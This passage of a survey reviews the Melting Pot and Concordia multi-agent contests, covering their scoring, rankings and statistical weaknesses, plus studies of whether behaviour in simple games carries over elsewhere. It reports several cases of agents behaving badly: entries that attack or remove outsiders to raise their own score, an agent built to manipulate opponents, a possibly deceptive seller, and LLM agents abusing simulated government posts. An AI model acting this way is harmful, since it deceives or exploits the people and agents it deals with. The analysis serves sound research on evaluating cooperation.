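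Economics also has a large empirical side. Economists estimate demand from purchases, run field experiments and compare places that changed a rule with places that did not. Sociologists conduct long surveys and observe institutions from within. Closer ties to this work could help AI researchers measure preferences and choose what to validate. The citation studies cannot show whether AI researchers draw on economic theory or empirical work, because the studies count both a theorem about contracts and a survey of household spending as economics.

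Researchers could answer part of this question by sorting the social-science works that multi-agent papers cite into theory and evidence. They could then check whether papers that cite more evidence, or have a social scientist as a co-author, are more likely to use real preference data and validation. If teams with social scientists built models as stylised as other teams' models, the distance between disciplines would be a poor explanation for the scarcity of realistic ones.

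Closer ties to the social sciences may have only a modest effect, since the researchers who built the older agent-based models worked largely within those fields and still struggled to validate their models. A sociologist on the team might have noticed that the town's residents change their minds, but the team would still need to interview them again five years later to measure the change.

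## Melting Pot: a shared test suite and its 2023 contest

Melting Pot is a suite of simulated worlds for testing how well agents get on with unfamiliar partners after training. Researchers at DeepMind released it in 2021 and more than doubled its size in 2022. Most of its tests are mixed-motive games, many of them sequential social dilemmas. These are richer than games defined by a payoff table, but they still produce a score. If researchers use the simplest games mainly because they need comparable results, a suite like this should lead some of them to switch.

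Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, complained that their field had no widely accepted test set, which made it hard to compare algorithms fairly. In image recognition, researchers train a program on one set of pictures and score it on another. Doing the same with simulated worlds would be laborious, because each new test world takes about as much work as a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues instead kept the same world and changed the other players. An agent that has only met cautious partners faces a new test when it meets an aggressive one, even on the same map.

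### How a test works

The simulated world, with its map, objects and rules, is called the substrate. Agents see a small part of it as coloured pixels and have to discover the rules by acting. Researchers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. The agents they submit for testing are called focal agents.

The evaluator then fills the remaining places with a background population, players that the focal agents have never encountered. A substrate and its background population together form a scenario. Researchers may use scenarios only for testing, during which the focal agents cannot train further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

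The background players are trained agents too. A designer decides how a player should behave, such as cleaning a river only while others are cleaning. The designer rewards the player for each part of that behaviour during training, joins the parts with a simple script, and rejects players that don't behave as intended in trial games.

In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players, which tests whether a group's cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adapt to local conventions. Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why both modes are needed. A manufacturer cannot know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic, so the cars have to drive well in either case. The 2021 version also had a mode in which every player was a copy of the same agent, to show what would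 happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

### A shared orchard

In the substrate Commons Harvest: Open, seven agents collect apples worth one point each. An eaten apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples remain nearby.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
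| None | 0 | Never grows back |

An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the game is nearly over. When there are other agents, an agent that spares the last apple may only be leaving it for another agent to take. If all the agents take the last apples for this reason, they destroy the orchard.

Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another player from the game. In one resident scenario, five focal agents share the orchard with two background players who fire readily and harvest too much. The focal agents do best if they spare the last apples and drive the background players away from the patches. In a second scenario, the background players harvest just as carelessly but never fire, so they should be easier to keep out.

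A variant, Commons Harvest: Closed, puts the apples in rooms that a single agent can defend. An agent that holds a room can harvest it sustainably, much as an owner would, while the agents outside get no apples.

### One score for every world

Melting Pot's main measure is the average reward of the focal agents, or focal per-capita return. For *m* focal agents it is

*R̄* = (1/*m*) Σ *R*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is the total reward that focal agent *i* can expect in the scenario. Because rewards differ widely between substrates, the designers rescale the result:

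score = (*R̄* − worst) / (best − worst)

The worst result usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that random agents average 4 points in the orchard and exploiters average 20. Two teams each enter five focal agents, and both play with the same two background players.

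| | Average of the five focal agents | Average of the two background players | Total for all seven | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 16 | 10 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Entry B | 18 | 0 | 90 | 0.875 |

Entry B wins, although the seven players collect less in total. Its agents may have behaved well, since the designers intended agents to drive off visitors who over-harvest. But they would get the same score for attacking harmless strangers. The score also doesn't depend on how the focal agents share their rewards. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents who took turns in the closed rooms might harvest just as much with less inequality, but would not score any higher.

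The designers considered counting every player's rewards, but in a purely competitive substrate these always add up to zero. They wanted a single measure for the whole suite, so they counted only the focal agents' rewards. They proposed the background players' rewards, and the equality of those rewards, as secondary measures.

The rescaling also causes problems. In one scenario of a substrate called Clean Up, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so its result is weak evidence of how well an agent could do. In another substrate, Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

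The ranking of standard algorithms changed between the two versions. In 2021, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C third. In 2022, a modified A3C came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a component that keeps rewards of different sizes on a common scale, which only V-MPO had used in 2021. The scenarios and the computing set-up also changed, so the two rankings do not show which algorithm is better at dealing with strangers.

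### What Melting Pot leaves out

Leibo and colleagues named language as the largest area of existing research they had left out. Melting Pot mostly leaves agents to invent their own institutions. Agapiou and colleagues hope that groups of agents will develop conventions, norms and institutions as they train. This suits research on how norms arise better than it suits comparing ready-made institutions, as CoopEval does.

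Melting Pot does include differing preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents tend 348 berry plants in three colours. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 points for green. An unripe berry ripens at each step with probability

*p* = 0.000005 × *b*

where *b* is the number of plants of its colour. If the colours are equally common, *b* is 116 and *p* is 0.00058. If all the plants are red, *b* is 348 and *p* is 0.00174, three times as high.

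An agent that prefers green therefore gains even if everyone plants red. In the time it takes to eat one green berry worth 2 points in the mixed field, it could eat about three red berries worth 3 points in total in an all-red field. Agreeing on a colour benefits everyone, unlike the town's choice of closing time, but the agents disagree about which colour to choose.

The designers also chose the values 2 and 1 and put them on the same scale for every agent. They didn't base these values on surveys or observed choices, so nobody has to work out how strongly one group's feelings should count against another's. To use the substrate as a model of a society, someone would need to replace these numbers with estimates from real people.

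### The 2023 contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation ran a Melting Pot contest with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at the NeurIPS 2023 conference. The foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* announced $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants. The credits and grants were meant to help researchers from underrepresented groups take part. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that the contest attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams.

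Each team had to enter agents for four substrates.

| Substrate | Players | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, with different favourite colours |
| Clean Up | 7 | Collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a nearby river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Gather "cooperate" or "defect" resources, then meet others and receive the matching payoffs |
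| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls for points, and break into other players' rooms |

In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. Twenty-three teams reached the final, which had 51 scenarios that participants had not been able to inspect. The organisers ran each entry 80 times per scenario and rescaled its results using the best and worst baselines from Melting Pot 2.0. The Melting Pot 2.0 baselines included V-MPO, OPRE and A3C's successor. Eight finalists beat the best baseline.

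Two of the 51 final scenarios had errors, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the software's release notes. One used the wrong background player and one duplicated another scenario. So few errors probably had little effect on the average scores.

The organisers wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, which they defined as the ability to reach one's own goals while promoting social welfare, across many environments and partners. They measured social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards. They said they chose this for simplicity and did not claim it was the best way to combine preferences. Yet the ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards. None of the contest's four substrates is purely competitive, so the designers' reason for leaving out the other players did not apply.

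### How the best entries worked

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its agents' rules by hand instead of training them. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a separate set of rules for each substrate:

- **Clean Up:** The team's agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others start harvesting apples. A cleaner also switches to harvesting if it has recently seen enough other players in the water.
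- **Territory: Rooms:** The agents begin by turning and firing in a fixed sequence. They treat any neighbour that does not do the same as an outsider, and try to shoot outsiders who come within reach.
- **Allelopathic Harvest:** They eat ripe berries, replant other colours as red and fire at green players within range. The team also submitted a version that favoured green.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** They prefer red resources, which another team's agents collected when they wanted to defect.

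Among the other leading teams, Tess-v1 trained its agents with extra rewards, such as one for cleaning the river, and MeltingTeam trained its agents in stages of increasing difficulty. A team called rookie combined learning with strategies fixed in advance. Monkey_king relied on rules, as the winners did, and had its agents line up by the river to identify each other and assign roles.

In Allelopathic Harvest, four of these five teams decided beforehand that their agents would plant red berries. Even monkey_king's agents that preferred green berries planted red ones. The agents therefore did not have to find a compromise between their different colour preferences.

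Trivedi and colleagues consider the contest a success because it attracted newcomers and several teams beat the baselines. They also found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players badly off. In one recording from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only background player and then shared its territory. The problem was worst among entries with handwritten rules. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between their own side and outsiders, and had not accounted for rules written to exploit it.

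Some teams that trained their agents had the same idea, however. Rookie's agents in Territory: Rooms painted certain walls first so that they could recognise each other. MeltingTeam thought the ideal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its own side and defect against outsiders, but it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone because they could not easily tell the two apart. The handwritten rules may therefore have done more harm mainly because they identified outsiders better.

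The organisers would have preferred to rank teams on each substrate separately, because the top two did very well on a few and badly on others. They also recommended several measures of social welfare and more varied scenarios, since the hidden scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. They could have included the background players' rewards with little extra work, because Melting Pot already had a measure for them.

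### Ability profiles

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest results to find out which abilities explained them. They used measurement layouts, statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its scores on tasks with known demands. Several of the researchers had also worked on the contest report, so the reanalysis was not independent.

The organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios using 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues reduced these to seven by removing labels that always occurred together and labels that were not associated with lower scores, because a real demand should make a scenario harder.

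The model gives each entry an ability θ for each demand and one base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. For demand *j* in a given scenario,

λⱼ = θⱼ if the demand is present, and λⱼ = ρ if it is absent.

The expected score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the seven values of λ, so a high ability in one area cannot fully make up for a low one in another. Actual scores vary around this product, and Bayesian inference is used to find which values of θ and ρ are plausible given an entry's results.

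In an invented example, entry C has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6, while entry D has a base chance of 0.85 and an ability of 0.9.

| | No demand present | Only reciprocity present |
|---|---|---|
| Entry C | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 |
| Entry D | 0.85⁷ = 0.32 | 0.85⁶ × 0.9 = 0.34 |

Entry C is worse at reciprocity and loses more than a third of its score when a scenario calls for it. It still scores higher in both scenarios, so someone who saw only the averages would probably pick it as the better partner.

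Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the contest. The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well where the scenarios made none of the seven demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better than some of the leaders at reciprocity and following conventions. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, possibly because few scenarios tested these abilities.

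They suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not matter. The rules of the winning entry, which they correctly describe as a handwritten policy tailored to each substrate, do not fully support this suggestion. In Clean Up, the entry's agents divided the work of maintaining a shared resource. They cooperated closely with each other and took advantage of outsiders, which made sense because the score counted only their own rewards.

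The finding about base chances is also partly built into the model. In a scenario with one demand, the base chance enters the product six times and the relevant ability only once. Because many demands were rare, an entry could hardly achieve a high average without a high base chance. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the base chance may reflect general competence, such as navigating a map.

The researchers could also have tested the model's predictions more severely. They averaged the scores over blocks of five runs, which gave 816 blocks for most entries, then used 653 blocks to fit the model and the other 163 to test it. Each scenario supplied 16 blocks, and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so they must have split at least one scenario's blocks between fitting and testing. The model was probably tested on further runs of scenarios already used to fit it. It still predicted poorly for some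 entries, which Tešić and colleagues left out of the profiles.

The contest report supports the point that a single score hides important differences. It includes simpler profiles of eight entries, and the overall winner was among the weakest of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Publishing such profiles would help people choose an agent for a particular purpose, but organisers who want to name a winner would still have to decide how much each ability counts.

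### Use since the contest

The scores themselves are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe agents built by 2023 and baseline algorithms that were older still. The suite remains in use, but recent users have adapted it in different ways:

- *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five games from the suite and tests them on a sixth. The original protocol keeps the game the same and changes the partners.
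- *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) uses Melting Pot to compare training methods. It describes training them "on every Melting Pot scenario", although the original rules reserve scenarios for testing, so the word may refer to substrates here.
- *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three substrates to check whether game characters with different personalities behave in recognisably different ways.

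The three papers show that researchers who use the same worlds may still produce results that can't be compared, because they train or test differently or measure different things. Three papers are too few to show how popular the suite is.

The hardware needed to train agents in Melting Pot is another obstacle. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, put it at more than 1,000 processors, unless researchers can wait a long time. The code for several of the original baseline algorithms is also not public. Their own suite has nine environments, mostly derived from Melting Pot 2.0, that run on graphics processors. Agents receive a grid of numbers instead of an image, and training is at least 50 times faster.

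SocialJax also measures behaviour directly, by counting the apples left in the orchard or the stretches of river that agents have cleaned. But Guo and colleagues do not list a set of unfamiliar background players among its features, so researchers who switch to it for its speed may lose the test with strangers that Melting Pot's designers considered essential.

Google DeepMind had planned to keep extending Melting Pot. As of September 2025, the latest release listed by Ecosyste.ms was from December 2024, and its main correction was to the two faulty contest scenarios. Some of Melting Pot's designers had meanwhile turned to Concordia, a library for simulations with language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) combines this library with Melting Pot's substrates, background populations, and resident and visitor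 modes.

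## Concordia: the 2024 contest for language-model agents

Melting Pot left out language, so its agents could not make promises, argue about a price or explain what they wanted. Concordia builds its simulated worlds mostly from language. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and several universities used it for a second contest, at the NeurIPS 2024 conference.

### How a simulation runs

An agent in Concordia writes a sentence describing the action it is attempting, such as "Alex makes breakfast". A game master then decides whether the attempt succeeds and what happens as a result. The role comes from games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player runs an imaginary world for the others. In Concordia, the game master is a language model, combined with ordinary program code where a rule has to be exact.

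*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Concordia works. Each agent receives an observation in English and stores it in a memory. The whole memory would not fit into the model's input, so the agent's code retrieves the relevant parts and assembles a short briefing. The briefing can include the model's own answers to questions such as "What kind of situation is this?" and "What kind of person am I?". The model then writes what such a person would do. The game master resolves conflicts between the agents' actions, records what happened, and sends out new observations.

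Researchers can also choose quantities for the game master to track, such as money. An agent with ten coins may try to buy a house, but the game master can reject the purchase. Researchers therefore don't have to list every possible action in advance, as they would for a payoff table. But the game master is a language model, so it can be wrong about what would happen.

Vezhnevets and colleagues thought the most urgent task for such simulations was to find out when their predictions hold in real life. The contest was instead meant to compare agents.

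### The five settings

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, describes the contest and its results. Before the contest, the organisers tagged each setting with the skills they expected it to require.

| Setting | What happens | Tagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants discuss strategy, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
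| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, although a pub may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Workers choose each day between striking and earning wages, and enough strikers can force the boss to raise pay | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
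| State formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance that their own people have to support | Negotiation, persuasion |

These settings still use stylised games. The reality show uses three of them directly, and the strike is a public goods game with characters and dialogue.

The organisers took background players and the resident and visitor modes from Melting Pot, and varied the time, place and number of players. They also gave each agent a life story that the agent's designers could not see. The final test used 14 scenarios that were new to the entrants.

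Entrants wrote the code that turns an agent's observations into instructions for a language model. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers limited how often an agent could call it at each step. In total, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent, compared with more than 600 people and over 100 teams in the Melting Pot contest.

### What the contest found

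The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario and did much worse in most of the others.

A cooperative outcome may score much higher in one scenario than in another, so an average of 0.426 does not mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. Suppose a seller values some fruit at 1 coin and a buyer values it at 5. The seller gains nothing if there is no deal and at most 4 coins if the buyer pays the full 5. If those are the two ends of the scale, splitting the gain equally at a price of 3 coins gives the seller a score of 0.5. In pub coordination, by contrast, all the friends might be able to score close to 1.

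The small standard error also understates the uncertainty about how agents would do in new situations. If the 14 scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the choice of scenarios alone would give the overall average a standard error of about 0.05, ten times the reported figure.

The organisers supplied a "rational agent" as the baseline, and only five entries performed significantly better than it. An earlier report by the organisers, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), counted 15 entries above the best baseline. The two figures are compatible because most of those 15 were too close to the rational agent for the difference to be clear.

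In the final, the top five entries and the rational agent played each other. The organisers rated agents with Elo, a system best known from chess.

| Agent | Rating in the first stage | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| In2AI MegaMind | 1588 (1st of 26) | 1433 (6th of 6) |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
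| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities, fell from first place to last. Its first-stage lead of 24 points over taehun_cgcal gives it an expected success rate of only 53% against that agent on the usual Elo scale, so the change in their order is not very surprising.

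The ranking also depended on the scoring method. When Smith and colleagues recalculated the first stage with four other methods, taehun_cgcal's place ranged from second to thirteenth. In the final, three voting methods put MegaMind fourth and the rational agent last. All the methods agreed on the top three finalists, so the choice of winner is more convincing than the first-stage order.

### Which skills lowered the scores

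Five of the tagged skills each lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios tested the intended skills. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the top agents from the baseline in their measurement layouts, a kind of statistical model also used for the Melting Pot contest.

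However, the effects of the tags are hard to separate from those of the settings. If each scenario carried the tags of its setting, coordination appeared only in the pubs and following conventions only in the reality show. Persuasion appeared in every setting except haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how haggling compares with the other four. Five settings provide one overall average and four differences, too little to measure eight separate effects. The statistical model can produce eight estimates only by relying on its prior assumptions. More settings, with the skills combined in different ways, would give a better test.

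Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the designers may have overfitted the agents, adapting them too closely to the practice scenarios. The organisers also deliberately included some uncooperative groups of background players in the final test, which could have lowered scores even for well-designed agents. Entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could also have affected scores. Running the final agents on the practice and test scenarios with the same model and similar background players would help to separate these causes.

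Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Fourteen felt limited by their computing resources, although the foundation had provided $33,000 in support. Teams that rated their programming skills highly tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.81 with rank, where first place is 1), while knowledge of game theory had little relation to rank (+0.20). With so few teams, this is weak evidence that the contest rewarded software engineering more than familiarity with the theory of cooperation.

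### Deciding in advance what counts as cooperation

The organisers built the settings so that they knew beforehand which behaviour was cooperative. They followed Schelling, who had reduced complicated group situations to choices between two options. Their protocol classifies strategies as cooperative or uncooperative, then scores an agent by the proportion of players who cooperate. Smith and colleagues say this lets them "sidestep" the problems of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

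This works best when everyone benefits from the same behaviour. In the labour setting, a successful strike raises the workers' wages at the boss's expense. Calling the strike cooperative takes the workers' side, since the boss may see it as collusion. A societal model would have to include the boss's loss and specify how much it counts.

The pub setting also leaves something out. In an invented example, four friends choose between two pubs. Three prefer the Anchor and one prefers the Bell. Each gets 3 points for being with the others and 1 more for being in the pub they prefer.

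| | Everyone at the Anchor | Everyone at the Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion who coordinated | 1 | 1 |
| Total points | 15 | 13 |
| Total if the fourth friend's favourite is worth 4 points | 15 | 16 |

The proportion who coordinated is the same in every case, so it indicates that the friends met but not whether they met in the better place. In the town's choice of closing time, no option is cooperative, so cooperation can't be counted. NeurIPS's early description of the contest, *The Concordia Contest*, had named "differing values" among the challenges for agents, but the scoring avoided the hardest part of that challenge.

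The contest did not apply the protocol exactly. According to the paper's appendix, a language model gave each agent points for what happened to it, and the ranking used these individual rewards. The organisers reasoned that agents in these settings had to cooperate to do well for themselves. They wrote that defecting "typically" lowered an agent's own performance, which allows for exceptions, especially among the uncooperative groups in the final test.

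The organisers also used a language model to describe how agents had behaved. In one haggling scenario, an agent playing an apple seller claimed to have paid two coins for each apple, then offered them for one and a half coins each and later for one and a quarter. If the claim was true, the seller would lose money at either price. The language model praised the seller's adaptability and cooperative intent. The claim may have been a bluff, so an observer would need to know the seller's real costs to judge whether the deal served both sides.

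### One small model for everyone

Every team was given the same model, Gemma 2, so teams with more money could not buy a stronger one, and the differences between entries had to come from their code. Gemma 2 was cheap, and the organisers chose it after comparing its cost and performance with those of other models, including Llama and Mistral.

The disadvantage is that the results describe a small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to its limitations, such as losing track of a goal, and report that models sometimes produced no meaningful output. Entrants found that an agent's dialogue often did not match its later actions. A stronger model might avoid these mistakes. The ranking of entries could also change, because code that guides a weak model through each step of reasoning might add little to a model that already reasons well.

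The paper names Gemma 2 as the only model needed to repeat the contest, so the same small model seems to have run both the game master and the players. A low score could result from a poor decision by an agent or a poor ruling by the game master.

CoopEval did the opposite, comparing six language models without letting entrants write code for each one. Combining the two approaches would be more informative. Researchers could run the 25 entries on several newer models with the same game master, then vary the game master and keep the players fixed. Smith and colleagues have released the code for the entries and the settings, but there appears to be no published rerun of the contest's scenarios with newer models.

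Researchers have used newer models in other Concordia simulations. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents government posts under three invented systems, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal. They used a separate language model to check the transcripts for abuses of power. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one governance failure serious enough to count.

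| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that the system of government generally matters more than the model. Both models did best under the socialist template, which distributed authority more widely, but each did worst under a different one. The percentages suggest only about ten runs for each combination. One small Qwen model failed in every run under all three systems. The researchers attribute this to its greater capability, but that is hard to reconcile with the much lower failure rates of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model.

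This study compares institutions, as a societal model would, but it measures rule-breaking rather than how well the government served people with different preferences. The labels describe simulation templates, so the results are not evidence about real communist or federal states. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that Concordia's game master may have influenced the results. They have rebuilt the simulation in other software but do not yet have comparable runs.

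In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) doubt that better models would solve the problem. They argue that a language model learns to predict what people write about their interests but has no interests of its own. They want researchers to use mixed-motive settings to train agents as well as test them.

Their own experiment shows how hard it is to build such a setting. They told agents in groups of four that each group shared a limited store of materials for eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50, lost 20 per period, and left the simulation if the reserve ran out. To survive, an agent had to withdraw more than 13.75 units per period on average, since (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75. Thirteen of the 60 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out, and none of the 540 agents in the experiment adopted a free-riding strategy.

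However, the program granted every request in full, so no agent's withdrawals could affect another agent. As Downes and colleagues admit, there was no social dilemma and nothing to gain from free-riding. A researcher can check for a dilemma in a payoff table by comparing four numbers, but in a richer simulation the instructions may describe a dilemma that the code does not contain.

### How rankings reward harming rivals

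A contest can give entrants a reason to harm each other even if its settings reward cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld analyses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026). Suppose entrant A has 300 points, entrant B has 350, and A can give up 1 point to make B lose 100. Both would end up with fewer points, but A would lead by 299 to 250. A benefits from doing this if the organisers reward the higher rank, but not if they pay each entrant in proportion to its points.

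Oesterheld considers payment in proportion to points the most principled solution but finds it impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering. He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Everyone plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank each group separately. Entrants therefore can't improve their ranking by harming an opponent, because they never play against anyone in their own ranking.

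The drawback of the split is that each entrant meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would normally face 39 opponents. The split reduces this to 20 (Oesterheld writes 19), because each entrant plays only the 20 in the other group. If results vary independently from one opponent to the next, the standard error of an entrant's average score grows by a factor of √(39/20), or about 1.4. The number of pairings falls from 780 to 400. Organisers could use the saved computing time to repeat matches, but this would not show how an agent deals with more kinds of opponent.

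In the first stage of the Concordia contest, the organisers' own players seem to have filled the other places in each scenario. Since those players were not ranked, entrants could not improve their rank by harming them. In the final, entrants played against the agents they were ranked with, which gave them an incentive to harm their opponents. Oesterheld notes that this incentive grows as the number of entrants falls, and that a contest between two is entirely zero-sum, so one side can gain only what the other loses. Splitting the six finalists into two groups of three, with each agent playing against the other group and ranked within its own, would remove the incentive but leave each agent with three opponents instead of five.

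There is no clear evidence that spite affected the final. But one team described its entry, peace_agent, as an adversarial agent for a "zero-sum competitive environment". The agent manipulated opponents by repeating and altering what they had said. The settings were meant to reward mutual gains, so the team had either misunderstood them or was thinking about the ranking. Oesterheld guesses that spite mattered little in most earlier Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offered few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. Negotiations in open-ended language probably offer more of them.

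The two-group design also works less well if the entries are public, because an outsider could run all the agents against each other and announce a single winner. That would restore the incentive to harm rivals. Oesterheld suggests that organisers could publish less information, such as ranks without scores. But the Concordia organisers reserved the right to withhold prizes from teams that did not release their code, and other researchers need the code to repeat the results. Publishing only ranks would also have hidden how close the leading agents were.

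### Later contests and version 2.0

The foundation's blog listed no second Concordia contest as of September 2026. Other organisers have kept running contests for language-model agents. *MindGames* (2026) describes one at NeurIPS 2025 that tested whether agents can reason about what others believe. In the IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition*, held in August 2026, agents and human players bargained, negotiated and tried to persuade each other for a share of $6,000 in prizes. Human opponents make this contest more realistic in one respect, because a strategy that works only on language models should do less well.

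Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of Concordia in August 2025. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can now assemble a game master from interchangeable parts, as they do a player, and can choose one that enforces strict rules or one that improvises. An agent can also represent an organisation, such as a company or a court, which makes it easier to include institutions in a model. The United Nations University has added a web application for people who don't write code, according to its announcement *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026).

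In a 2025 report, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three reasons for building a simulation: comparing AI systems, telling a good story and modelling the real world. They argue that the same software can support all three, but that no single scenario can serve them equally well. Comparing systems requires standard conditions and a clear measure of success, while modelling the real world requires behaviour based on evidence and testable predictions.

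A contest designer might give the town a compromise that benefits everyone, so that agents could score well by finding it. A researcher trying to predict the town's response could include that compromise only if it was really available to the residents.

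## Experiments on whether behaviour in simple games predicts behaviour elsewhere

Researchers lose little by relying on simple games if behaviour in those games predicts behaviour in richer settings. Economists have long argued about whether it does for people, and in 2026 several teams ran related tests with language models. The answer depends partly on whether a game is meant to predict a ranking (which agents cooperate more than others), an average (how much a group cooperates overall) or individual conduct (what each agent does in given circumstances).

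### People inside and outside the laboratory

Economists measure altruism, trust and fairness with small games played for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, warned that people may behave differently outside the laboratory. Participants have chosen to take part and know a researcher is watching. The stakes, context and moral significance of a choice may also differ from ordinary life.

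Levitt and List write a person's utility as

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the strength of social norms against the action and *s* the degree of scrutiny. *W* is the utility from wealth and *M* the moral cost or benefit. Scrutiny raises the moral cost of acting selfishly, so people should appear more generous in a laboratory than when nobody is watching.

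In an invented example, five people can each keep £5, which is worth 5 points to them, or give it away. Each person keeps it if the moral penalty for doing so is below 5 points, and being watched adds 3 points to that penalty.

| Person | Moral cost when alone | Choice when alone | Moral cost in the laboratory | Choice in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Keeps | 3.5 | Keeps |
| B | 1.5 | Keeps | 4.5 | Keeps |
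| C | 3 | Keeps | 6 | Gives |
| D | 4 | Keeps | 7 | Gives |
| E | 6 | Gives | 9 | Gives |

A researcher who concluded from the laboratory that C, D and E are more generous than A and B would rank them correctly, but would put the average at 60% instead of 20% and make wrong predictions for C and D. If being watched affected only A and B, adding 5 points to their costs, then A, B and E would give in the laboratory and the ranking would be wrong too.

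In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared behaviour in games with behaviour outside the laboratory. Their 363 participants, mostly current and former students in London, played seven games on one day. On another day they did an unrelated task, collected their pay in small notes and coins, and met a research assistant on the way out. The assistant asked them to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or donate to one of two charities or to the laboratory.

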